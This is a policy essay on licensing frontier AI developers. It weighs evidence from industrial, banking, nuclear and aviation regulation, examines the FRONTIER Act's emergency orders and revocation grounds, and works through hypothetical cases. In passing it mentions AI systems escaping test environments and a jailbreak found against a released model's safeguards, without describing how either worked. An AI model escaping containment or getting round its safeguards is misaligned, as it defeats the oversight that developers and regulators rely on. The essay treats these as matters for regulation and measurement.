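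The department had inspectors at every plant, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44. At 42 of those, the plant's hazard analysis was incomplete. The resident inspectors could tell whether a plant followed its plan but not whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it could take up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. An auditor who checks whether an AI developer follows its own framework likewise can't tell whether the framework is any good.

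### Studies with a comparison group

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) provides much better evidence. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required a state-authorised planner to certify each plan but didn't require the factory to carry it out. Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at those under such laws with changes at those elsewhere.

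Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. The laws cut releases by roughly 30%, but the effect was no longer detectable after about six years. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* summarises an earlier version of the analysis, which found an extra reduction of nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar facilities.

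Massachusetts reported that toxic emissions fell by 87% between 1990 and 1999 and gave its planning law part of the credit, but several New England states without such a law also beat the national average. Estimates of the law's effect therefore depend heavily on the comparison group. Bennear's design removes much of this problem. Its main remaining limitation is its outcome measure, because factories report their own releases and a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

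*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examined injuries at American workplaces certified to OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing health and safety, using data from 1995 to 2016. Certified workplaces were already safer than others before certification, so the researchers matched them with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Certification reduced cases of injury and illness by 20%. However, these companies had chosen to adopt the standard, and a company that adopts it reluctantly may benefit less.

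Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe a less encouraging study of British industrial sites with formal environmental management systems. These sites kept better records and trained workers better than similar sites without such systems, but they had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. An inspector who checked only records and training would have thought them safer. Most of the studies that Coglianese and Nash review do find some improvement, though many rely on what managers said about their own performance.

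The studies suggest that organisational rules can reduce ordinary harms by a useful amount, at least for a few years. The US National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a study of pipelines and offshore drilling, suggests the effect may fade because companies deal with the easy problems first and planning then becomes paperwork. Offshore workers call this "pencil-whipping", meaning extensive documents that have little to do with what happens on the rig. Some small firms covered by US hazardous-chemical rules also moved stock off-site to stay below the legal threshold, and stored some of it unsafely.

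A rule's effect on catastrophes is much harder to measure. Suppose each of five AI developers has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a new rule halves that chance. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 36% without the rule (0.98^50) and 60% with it (0.99^50). Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence that the rule worked. Bennear compared 31,000 factories, but there are far too few frontier developers for a similar comparison.

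Investigations of individual bank failures can partly fill this gap by documenting what supervisors knew and what they did about it, but they can't show how often supervision succeeds, because investigators rarely write long reports on banks that fixed their problems.

### Silicon Valley Bank: findings without consequences

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, so its supervisors had noticed many problems. Seven weeks later, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published the Fed's own review, which describes what happened to those warnings.

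The bank's assets had tripled in two years, to more than $200 billion. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about how the bank prepared for sudden withdrawals, yet rated its ability to meet withdrawals as satisfactory. In May 2022 they criticised the board's oversight, the risk management programme and internal audit. That August they downgraded the bank's governance rating and began drafting a formal agreement to make it fix the problems. The agreement was still unfinished when the bank failed seven months later.

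The bank also had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. That spring its own model showed that it was breaching its limits on interest-rate risk. Managers changed the model's assumptions about how long customers would leave their money in the bank, which lowered the reported risk even though the bank had sold no bonds. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and by the next morning they had asked for about $100 billion more.

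This case gives some support to conditions on governance. The weak board and the vacant post were warning signs that supervisors could see without forecasting interest rates. But supervisors had examined interest-rate risk less closely, and issued no formal finding on how the bank modelled it until November 2022, after rates had risen steeply.

Barr blamed slow escalation partly on a change in supervisory culture, which had led staff to collect more and more evidence before acting. He also blamed looser rules for banks of this size, though supporters of those rules dispute this. Whatever the cause, the supervisors' findings carried no automatic consequences. A licence could set a deadline for fixing each serious finding and specify what the company must stop doing if it misses it.

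### Davis-Besse: waiting for proof

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Leaking boric acid had eaten through roughly six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant. According to a 2004 investigation by Congress's audit office, they knew about several warning signs, including boric acid deposits on the lid and filters that kept clogging with rust, but didn't recognise how serious they were. The commission had also consistently rated the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer, which made close scrutiny seem less urgent.

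By August 2001 another plant had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid, so the commission asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. Commission staff drafted an order to close its plant, but their managers accepted a compromise date of 16 February instead.

The commission's inspector general later concluded that this decision was made largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He also found that the commission had in practice demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although its own standard was whether it had reasonable assurance of safety. The commission's chairman rejected these conclusions. FirstEnergy had also misled officials about how well it had inspected the lid, and in 2006 it paid $28 million to avoid prosecution.

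Judging by Davis-Besse, ARI's proposal to put the burden of proof on AI developers could fail if officials were reluctant to enforce it. They may be reluctant because a shutdown has an immediate and visible cost, while the accident it is meant to prevent might never have happened anyway.

The case also shows the limits of reading records. The company's documents described inspections of the lid, but someone had to look at the bare metal to learn its condition. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is testing the model.

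### Boeing: certification by the company's own staff

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. When Congress investigated the 737 MAX, about 1,500 employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. This resembles an AI developer evaluating its own models while a small agency reviews the results.

The MAX had a new automatic system that could push the aircraft's nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing extended the system to lower speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but that key certification engineers did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered the system on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

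Boeing's own records contained some warnings. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. A regulator could have asked for these figures without examining an aircraft, but it would still have needed engineers to discover that one faulty sensor could cause a crash.

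The FAA also hesitated after the first crash. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It had already ordered new instructions for pilots. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened three months after the estimate.

The trouble at Boeing came from pressure on the staff doing the delegated certification work and from a late change that the right officials never learned about, not from delegation alone. The FAA has delegated such work for decades, during which flying became far safer. AI developers change their models much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft, so a regulator that delegated evaluations would need to hear about every change that could undermine an earlier result.

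In 2020 Congress tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers and told the FAA to require them to have safety management systems. Boeing already had a voluntary system by January 2024, but it had not reached much of the workforce. That month a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts. In February, experts who had begun their review before the accident reported that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

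### What British regulators found about their own regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives answerable for parts of a bank, is the main precedent for personal accountability at AI developers. When the Prudential Regulation Authority evaluated the regime in December 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. The Financial Conduct Authority reached a more mixed view in 2019 after interviewing people at banks. Senior managers said they understood what they were accountable for, but many firms struggled to explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

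Most of this evidence is the opinion of people the two regulators supervise. Banks have a reason not to tell a supervisor that its flagship reform has changed nothing. They also have a reason to complain about expensive rules, so their favourable answers have some value, but those answers don't show that misconduct or bank failures became less common.

The regime covered banks from March 2016, insurers from December 2018 and most other financial firms from December 2019. Researchers could have used these staggered dates for a stronger study, comparing complaints or misconduct at firms already under the regime with those at firms not yet covered, much as Bennear compared factories in different states. Neither regulator's evaluation did this, so it remains uncertain how much the regime reduced harm.

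### Applying this evidence to AI developers

The safety frameworks of nuclear power and similar industries are less proven than writers who apply them to AI tend to suggest, and AI differs from these industries in ways that weaken the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of such writing, describes research on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic" that AI rules can build on proven frameworks.

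Regulators of those industries already knew a good deal about how things go wrong. Engineers understood that boric acid corrodes steel, and bankers knew that bonds lose value when interest rates rise, but supervisors failed to apply that knowledge at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank. An AI regulator might do everything its predecessors neglected and still miss a danger that nobody has yet described. The measured effects don't transfer either, since a 20% fall in workplace injuries is almost no guide to how much a risk committee would reduce the chance of losing control of an AI system.

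Some lessons depend less on the technology. Officials in all three cases saw signs of trouble before the worst happened but hesitated because acting would be expensive and the evidence was incomplete. Officials regulating AI would face the same pressure, probably with weaker evidence. In any industry, it would help to attach consequences to unresolved findings and to give the regulator its own experts. Britain's offshore regulator must be satisfied with an operator's safety plan before work begins, which the National Academies note requires a large technical staff. The American pipeline agency, which finds it harder to hire, reviews plans after work has begun.

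The fading effect that Bennear found could be different for AI, though nobody has data to settle this. If planning helps most in the first few years, a law passed early would bring its benefits when many people expect the greatest danger. Alternatively, each new model may create problems that last year's plan didn't cover, so a developer might never run out of easy ones to fix.

An AI regulator could measure whether its rules work even if it oversaw only a handful of companies. The National Academies suggest tracking near misses and other events that may precede a disaster. AI developers have already had such events, including the escapes from test environments in July 2026. A rising count would be hard to interpret, because better reporting also raises it. The regulator could avoid that problem by planting faults and staging attempts to steal a dummy file, since it would know how many it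 had arranged and could repeat them often enough to see a trend.

Frontier AI changes faster than banking or nuclear power, and this is the difference that matters most for enforcement. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed 16 months after the first serious findings on withdrawals, and the corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over years. If a supervisor spent 16 months escalating a finding at a frontier developer, the company would probably have replaced the model in question several times by then.

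## Suspending or revoking a developer's permission

A licensing law can set out in advance the consequence of each kind of failing, up to loss of the licence, so that findings don't pile up unresolved as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. Several good reasons for revoking a developer's licence are unrelated to how dangerous its models are. But the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal bill on this subject, focuses on danger. It would let officials halt a model that threatened an imminent catastrophe, but would not let them suspend a developer for lying to them.

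### The steps from a warning to revocation

The table shows how a licensing authority could escalate a case against the imaginary developer Alder.

| Step | What the regulator does | What Alder can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells Alder in writing which condition it has broken | Everything |
| Corrective order | Sets a date for a repair, such as replacing a faulty access system | Everything, if it meets the date |
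| Fine | Seeks a penalty for the breach | Everything |
| Restriction | Bars one activity, such as large training runs | Serve customers and run smaller experiments |
| Suspension | Halts all licensed activity until Alder meets stated conditions | Keep its staff and models, and ask to resume |
| Revocation | Ends the licence | Apply again as a newcomer would |

Officials needn't take these steps in order, and a fine may take longer than a suspension. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks a civil penalty for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury trial. A regulator that wanted to fine Alder for false statements might therefore have to win a trial, while agencies can still suspend licences in their own proceedings. A fine also does nothing about the danger in the meantime, so if Alder is guarding its weights badly, restricting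 who may handle them helps sooner.

### What existing law requires

Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act lets the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission revoke a licence for a material false statement, a failure to build or run the plant as the licence specifies, or a breach of the act or the commission's rules. It can also revoke one if it learns of conditions that would have justified refusing the original application.

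Legislators would need to be careful in copying that last ground into an AI law, because its scope depends on what applicants must show. If a developer has to show only that its security and management are sound, the ground covers only problems with the company itself. If it also has to show that its models are safe, an alarming model evaluation becomes a reason for revocation.

Under nuclear law, silence can count as a material false statement, and the regulator doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive. A federal appeals court held this in 1978, in a case about a Virginia utility that had not told regulators about evidence of a geological fault at the site of its North Anna plant.

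The FAA's broader test, based on safety and the public interest, covers failings that nobody thought to list, but makes it harder for companies to predict what would lead to the loss of their certificate. The agency's enforcement policy has generally called for revocation when someone deliberately falsifies a required record, even if no accident follows.

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to give a licence holder written notice of the facts and an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance" before it starts proceedings to suspend or revoke the licence. The act makes exceptions for wilful breaches and for cases in which public health, interest or safety requires faster action. A developer that forgot to renew an employee's vetting certificate would therefore get a chance to correct the mistake, but one that deliberately hid a theft would have no such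 right.

Federal courts disagree about when a company's breach counts as wilful. Some accept careless disregard of a rule, while others have required something close to deliberate misconduct. An AI licensing law could define "wilful". Neither exception removes a licence holder's right to a hearing if the licensing law provides one.

### Grounds that need no model evaluation

A regulator could prove each of the following grounds without running a model.

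| Ground | Evidence that proves it | How the company would contest it |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the regulator | The filing, and internal documents that contradict it | The statement was true, trivial or an honest mistake |
| Concealed incident | Logs and messages showing what staff knew and when | The event didn't meet the legal definition, or staff didn't yet understand it |
| Refused inspection | The inspector's request and the company's reply | The request went beyond the inspector's powers, or sought lawyers' advice |
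| Serious security breach | Access logs, a forensic report and the security rules in force | The company had taken every required precaution |
| Repeated breach of conditions | Earlier findings and missed deadlines | The earlier findings were wrong, or the company had fixed the problems |
| Unfit owner or manager | Convictions, bans from other industries, share registers | The person has left, sold the shares or has no real influence |

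Suspending a developer's permission for refusing an inspection raises a constitutional question. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business won't let them in. It has made exceptions for closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. AI developers might argue that they don't belong on that list. A law could reduce the doubt by providing a quick way to get a warrant and allowing suspension only if a developer refuses an inspector who has one.

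A company shouldn't automatically lose its licence after a security breach. A foreign intelligence service might get past the security of a developer that had done everything the rules required, and a developer that expected to lose its licence after any theft would have a strong reason to conceal it. Suspending or revoking a licence over a breach works better if the regulator must show that the company neglected a required precaution. Concealing a breach could then carry a heavier sanction than suffering one, so that reporting it honestly was always safer.

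If an owner or manager is unfit, the obvious remedy is to remove that person. A regulator could, for example, order an investor to sell within 90 days and suspend the licence only if the company or the investor refused. Repeated breaches are harder to judge because a large developer with hundreds of duties will break some of them every year. The regulator could count only serious breaches, or failures to fix the same breach, so that filing many forms late would not be grounds for revocation.

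Officials could also misuse these grounds. If they feared a model but couldn't prove it was dangerous, they might search the company's filings for a mistake that would justify a suspension. A developer could more easily expose such a pretext if the regulator had to publish its usual sanctions for each type of breach and explain any departure from them.

### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives text, by contrast, makes danger the only basis for its emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

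After consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security, the Secretary would have to set out the finding in writing, with the facts and main reasons. If the Secretary had published methods for judging such risks, the finding would also need a technical assessment that applied them. But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary who published none could skip the assessment.

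The Secretary could issue a narrow order that bars particular users, blocks one way of reaching the model, or allows its use only with specified safeguards. Each order would have to give a timetable for compliance, any corrective action that would remove the danger, and the criteria for lifting the order. It would bind the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and helped to violate it. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned versions released under a new name, and later models trained substantially on its outputs.

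A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary determines in writing that the danger is too imminent to wait. A final order requires the full written finding. The table shows the slowest timetable if the developer asks for a hearing.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
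| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary to decide the case |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

At the hearing, the Secretary must share the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. Nuclear regulators use the same phrase for orders that take effect immediately, and treat it as similar to the probable cause police need for an arrest. This standard would be much easier to meet than proving that a catastrophe was likely. The Secretary could also choose the hearing officer.

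The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. The Secretary would have to lift an order once the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift one. Congress would receive every order within three days. The Secretary would publish final orders, with redactions, but not provisional ones.

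This timetable has a flaw that could leave a dangerous model unrestricted. A final order is possible only while a provisional one is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after the Secretary has decided the case. If the decision took until day 46, the provisional order would have lapsed, and the Secretary couldn't issue another against the same activity without materially different facts. An understaffed department could lose its case by finishing a hearing a few days late. Congress could fix this by letting a judge briefly extend the provisional order.

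Another flaw could hurt a developer whose model was safe. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had been issued, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore halt a model for 45 days and then let the order lapse without having to defend it in court. Alder would lose about $370 million in revenue if the order covered everything it sold.

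The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The order would normally stay in force during the case, but the court could set it aside if it was arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this test ask whether officials considered the evidence and reached a reasonable decision, and don't decide for themselves how dangerous the model is.

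The fine for defying an order could reach $10 million a day for each violation. Alder takes in about $8.2 million a day, so it would lose money by carrying on if fined the maximum. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $137 million a day and might treat the fine as a business expense. The criminal penalties would matter more to that company, since anyone who wilfully broke an order or directed others to break it could face up to ten years in prison.

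According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, these orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would bind even the president, and would prevent officials from using other powers, such as the export controls of June 2026, for that reason. It would protect developers from improvised orders, but if the emergency procedure had a gap, such as the day-45 problem, the government would have no other way to restrict a model because of such a risk.

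Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill still lets the government block dangerous models, but they don't describe the procedure in enough detail to show whether the bill keeps these periods and tests.

### Other emergency powers and Anthropic's draft

Other members of Congress have proposed similar powers. A July bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a power to block models with a legal duty of care for AI companies (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce what Representative Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency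 authority" for models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). The Secretary would get this authority almost immediately, without the 18-month delay.

All of these powers are aimed at dangerous models, so officials would need evidence about a model to use them. The bills differ mainly in who has to be convinced by that evidence and when.

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal judge before it could block a model. Hashim explains that the department would need to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an independent evaluator said. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, its users and the public.

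Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This omission could change the outcome of close cases. Suppose blocking a model for three months would cost its users $1 billion, and there is a 1% chance that the model would otherwise cause $500 billion in damage. A judge who weighed both would compare $1 billion with an expected $5 billion and block the model, but one who gave more weight to the harms listed in the draft might refuse.

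The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a suspension order harder to get than under existing law. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so a judge might have to decide a technical dispute with no official standard to apply.

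Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. He attributed the draft's weaknesses to Anthropic's wish to protect itself after a "capricious" executive branch targeted it. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language overriding state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

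One reason to involve a judge early is that a government could use an emergency power to punish a company it disliked. Federal courts can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, and orders issued without hearing the other side normally last at most 14 days. Congress could let the Secretary halt a model immediately for 14 days and require a judge's approval to extend the halt. A judge would then see every order, and the government wouldn't have to win a full technical argument before acting.

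### Revoking an auditor's licence

The July text contains a power to revoke licences, but only those of the IVOs that would assess the largest developers. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to include six findings that require revocation.

| Finding about the IVO | Whether it depends on model results |
|---|---|
| Its plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate | Usually not, unless the plan overstates what its tests can detect |
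| It departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work | No |
| A material change compromises its independence from the AI industry | No |
| Models it verified don't achieve acceptable levels of risk mitigation | Yes |
| New technology has made its methods obsolete | Yes, though on evidence about models in general |
| It breaks its other duties under the bill | Usually not, for example if it files a report late |

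An IVO could therefore lose its licence for submitting a misleading plan, while a developer that misled the government would face only penalties and court orders. Congress could apply four of the six findings to developers with little rewriting, since those four concern honesty, independence and compliance.

An IVO can keep its licence despite the finding about failed models if it had already reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, and the developer's failure to carry out the fix was to blame. This defence is fair to a careful IVO whose client ignored it. It also encourages IVOs to protect themselves by listing every weakness they can think of, which would make the important ones harder to find.

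Because revocation is mandatory once the Under Secretary makes one of these findings, an official who thought it too harsh might avoid making the finding. Revocation would also hurt very large developers that had done nothing wrong, because they must retain a licensed IVO and the bill sets no period for replacing one that loses its licence. Read literally, the bill could make such a developer owe up to $1 million a day while it looked for another IVO. The regulations could allow time for this, such as 90 days.

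### A hidden theft at Alder

Suppose that on 3 March Alder's security team discovers that somebody has used a contractor's account to copy the weights of its newest model. The next day the chief executive tells staff to record the transfer as maintenance. On 31 March Alder certifies to its regulator that nobody has had unauthorised access to its weights. Meanwhile, independent evaluators test the model and find that it can't help a novice build a weapon and shows no sign of deceiving its developer. On 14 June a former security engineer tells the regulator about the theft.

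The regulator can prove two grounds from documents alone. The transfer logs and the chief executive's message show that Alder concealed an incident, and the certificate of 31 March is a false statement. A third ground, a serious security breach, depends on whether Alder had neglected a required precaution. The message also casts doubt on whether the chief executive is fit for the post.

Alder would probably argue that its staff weren't sure the transfer was a theft. The message makes this hard to argue, since there was no need to disguise ordinary maintenance. Alder might also argue that the theft was harmless because the model had passed every test. But thieves can fine-tune a stolen model or give it better tools. The lie also weakens the evidence of safety, because evaluators often rely on what a developer tells them, as METR did with Mythos 5.1.

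A licensing authority could skip the warning, since Alder already knew its duty. It could immediately order Alder to preserve its logs, close the contractor's account and let outside specialists look for other missing copies. It would ask a court to fine Alder, and would bar the company from starting large training runs until the specialists had finished. If the board obstructed the specialists, the authority could suspend Alder's research and internal deployment but let it keep serving existing customers, because the service is no more dangerous than before the theft.

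Whether to revoke the licence would depend on who else knew. If the directors learned of the theft in June, dismissed the chief executive and handed over the records, a suspension with conditions would probably be enough. If they had approved the false certificate, the regulator could no longer trust statements from anyone at the top of the company, which would favour revoking the licence.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Alder would have had to report the theft by 6 March. By 14 June it would have been 100 days late, and the maximum penalty would have been $100 million, or about 12 days' revenue. The attorney general could also ask a court to order Alder to comply. But an emergency order would be hard to justify when every test suggested that the model was harmless, and the order couldn't retrieve the stolen copy. If Alder had instead lied in its annual registration, the penalty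 would have been $10,000 a day, or less than two minutes' revenue.

The regulator might never have heard about the theft if the engineer had still worked at Alder, because the July bill wouldn't protect an employee dismissed for reporting it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations, although the engineer could have used the bill's confidential channel for safety incidents.

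### An honest developer with an alarming model

In the opposite case, Birch, the developer that spends $2 billion a year, has good security, experienced managers and no unresolved findings. Its evaluators find that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and that the model's safeguards often fail. Birch reports the results the same day. It believes it can repair the safeguards while customers continue to use the model, but the regulator thinks this is too dangerous.

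None of the six grounds applies, because Birch has told the truth, admitted inspectors, met its conditions and guarded its weights. A regulator with only those grounds would have to let Birch continue or invent a breach. To stop the model lawfully, the regulator would need the power to act because the model is dangerous, and it would have to defend the evaluators' methods against Birch's experts.

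The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are meant for this situation, but they would not cover Birch because its largest training run fell below the compute threshold in the July text.

Even where such a power applies, officials should not use it as a punishment. Birch found the danger because it tested thoroughly, and fining it or suspending its licence would encourage other developers to test less. The regulator could restrict the model until its safeguards worked, leave the rest of the company alone and record that Birch had done nothing wrong. Shutting down an honest company would also stop the people best able to fix its model from working on it.

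### What happens after revocation

Revoking a licence ends a company's permission, but its model weights, computers and researchers still exist, and its customers still depend on it. Some may have built its models into their products, and hospitals or public agencies may use them every day. If a developer loses its licence for dishonesty, its released models may be no more dangerous than before, so a regulator could stop new training at once and give customers several months to leave. If the released model is itself dangerous, though, keeping it in service prolongs the danger.

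Large American banks must write plans for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. An AI licence could require a similar plan, with a list of critical customers, a tested way to move them to another supplier, and enough money to keep the service running during the move. Customers would need time to test a replacement, because two models given the same instructions can behave differently.

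Somebody must also take charge of the model weights after a revocation. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revokes a nuclear licence, it may immediately retake possession of the plant's special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Congress wrote that rule in 1954, when the government owned all such material. A developer, however, owns its weights, so a government that seized them might have to pay compensation. Officials would also need a building secure enough to hold them. Deleting the weights would be safer but could destroy evidence. Nobody could be certain, either, that a dishonest developer had handed over every copy. An alternative is to encrypt the weights on site and split the key between the regulator and a court.

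Researchers can leave much faster than officials can organise a seizure. When OpenAI's staff threatened to resign in November 2023, Microsoft had already offered them jobs. Most non-compete agreements are unenforceable in California, so a regulator there couldn't keep a team together by contract. Data-centre owners would also soon rent the company's computers to someone else. Public safety might improve if the staff and computers went to better-run developers, but those developers would also gain market power and probably some of the failed company's secrets. The regulator might have no power over a rival abroad.

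A caretaker manager could slow this down. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took control and moved the business into a temporary bank under a new chief executive. It offered employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay, and sold most of the business about two weeks later. Nuclear law also lets the commission order someone to take possession of a plant and run it after its licence has been revoked, if the public needs the plant. The owner is compensated.

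The FDIC has advantages that an AI regulator would lack. It has regular practice at such takeovers and an insurance fund, which it initially expected would lose about $20 billion on Silicon Valley Bank. It can also usually find another bank to buy the business. An AI caretaker would need to pay enormous computing bills and keep engineers who could find other jobs within days. Because there are so few frontier developers, the most likely buyer would be a direct competitor. The job would be more manageable if all new training stopped and the caretaker only had to run existing models and keep them secure.

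### Whether a regulator would dare to revoke

These consequences might persuade a regulator never to revoke a licence. In 2012 HSBC admitted serious failures to prevent money laundering, including by Mexican drug cartels. A conviction could have led American officials to consider revoking the charter of its US bank. The Justice Department instead accepted a $1.9 billion settlement. A 2016 report by Republican staff of a House committee found that senior officials had overruled prosecutors who wanted to bring charges, partly because the officials feared for the financial system.

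Officials also have reason to fear a mistake they can't undo. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had to stop auditing public companies after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later, but by then the firm's clients and almost all of its 28,000 American employees had left. An AI developer that won its appeal after six months might likewise have lost all its researchers by then.

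Regulators are more willing to impose sanctions that a company can survive. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The commission had lost confidence in the people running the reactors, although the reactors themselves had not crossed any new danger threshold. The plant stayed shut for about two years while its owner replaced managers and retrained staff. The owner kept its licence, and customers could get electricity from other plants.

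The Federal Reserve punished Wells Fargo, a bank too important to close, by limiting its growth. In February 2018, after employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its governance. Wells Fargo continued to serve its customers, but it couldn't grow as its rivals did until the Fed lifted the limit in June 2025.

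An AI regulator could similarly bar Alder from any training run larger than its biggest so far, 3 × 10^26 operations, until it had fixed its management. Customers would keep their service, and Alder would have a strong reason to cooperate before its competitors moved ahead. But a fixed limit would weaken much faster than it did at a bank. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, a run at the limit 12 months later could achieve what would have taken 1.8 × 10^27 operations when the regulator imposed it. The regulator would have to lower the limit regularly to keep the same pressure on Alder.

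## How the US government restricted model releases in 2026 without a licensing law

In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models about a day after receiving a complaint. No law required Anthropic to have a licence to release them. The administration then got OpenAI to hold back its next model just by asking.

### From Mythos to the June executive order

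In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company considered it too risky to distribute widely. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic first shared it with a limited group of companies and institutions.

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Defense Department. It had refused contract terms that would let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes", citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Early in the year the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a warning aimed at Pentagon contractors, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

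On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom developers and officials would choose together.

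Another clause provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. The clause gives officials no new power to require a licence, but it does not ban licensing, and the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

### The export controls of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

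On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. the next day the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

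Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national access to either model (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

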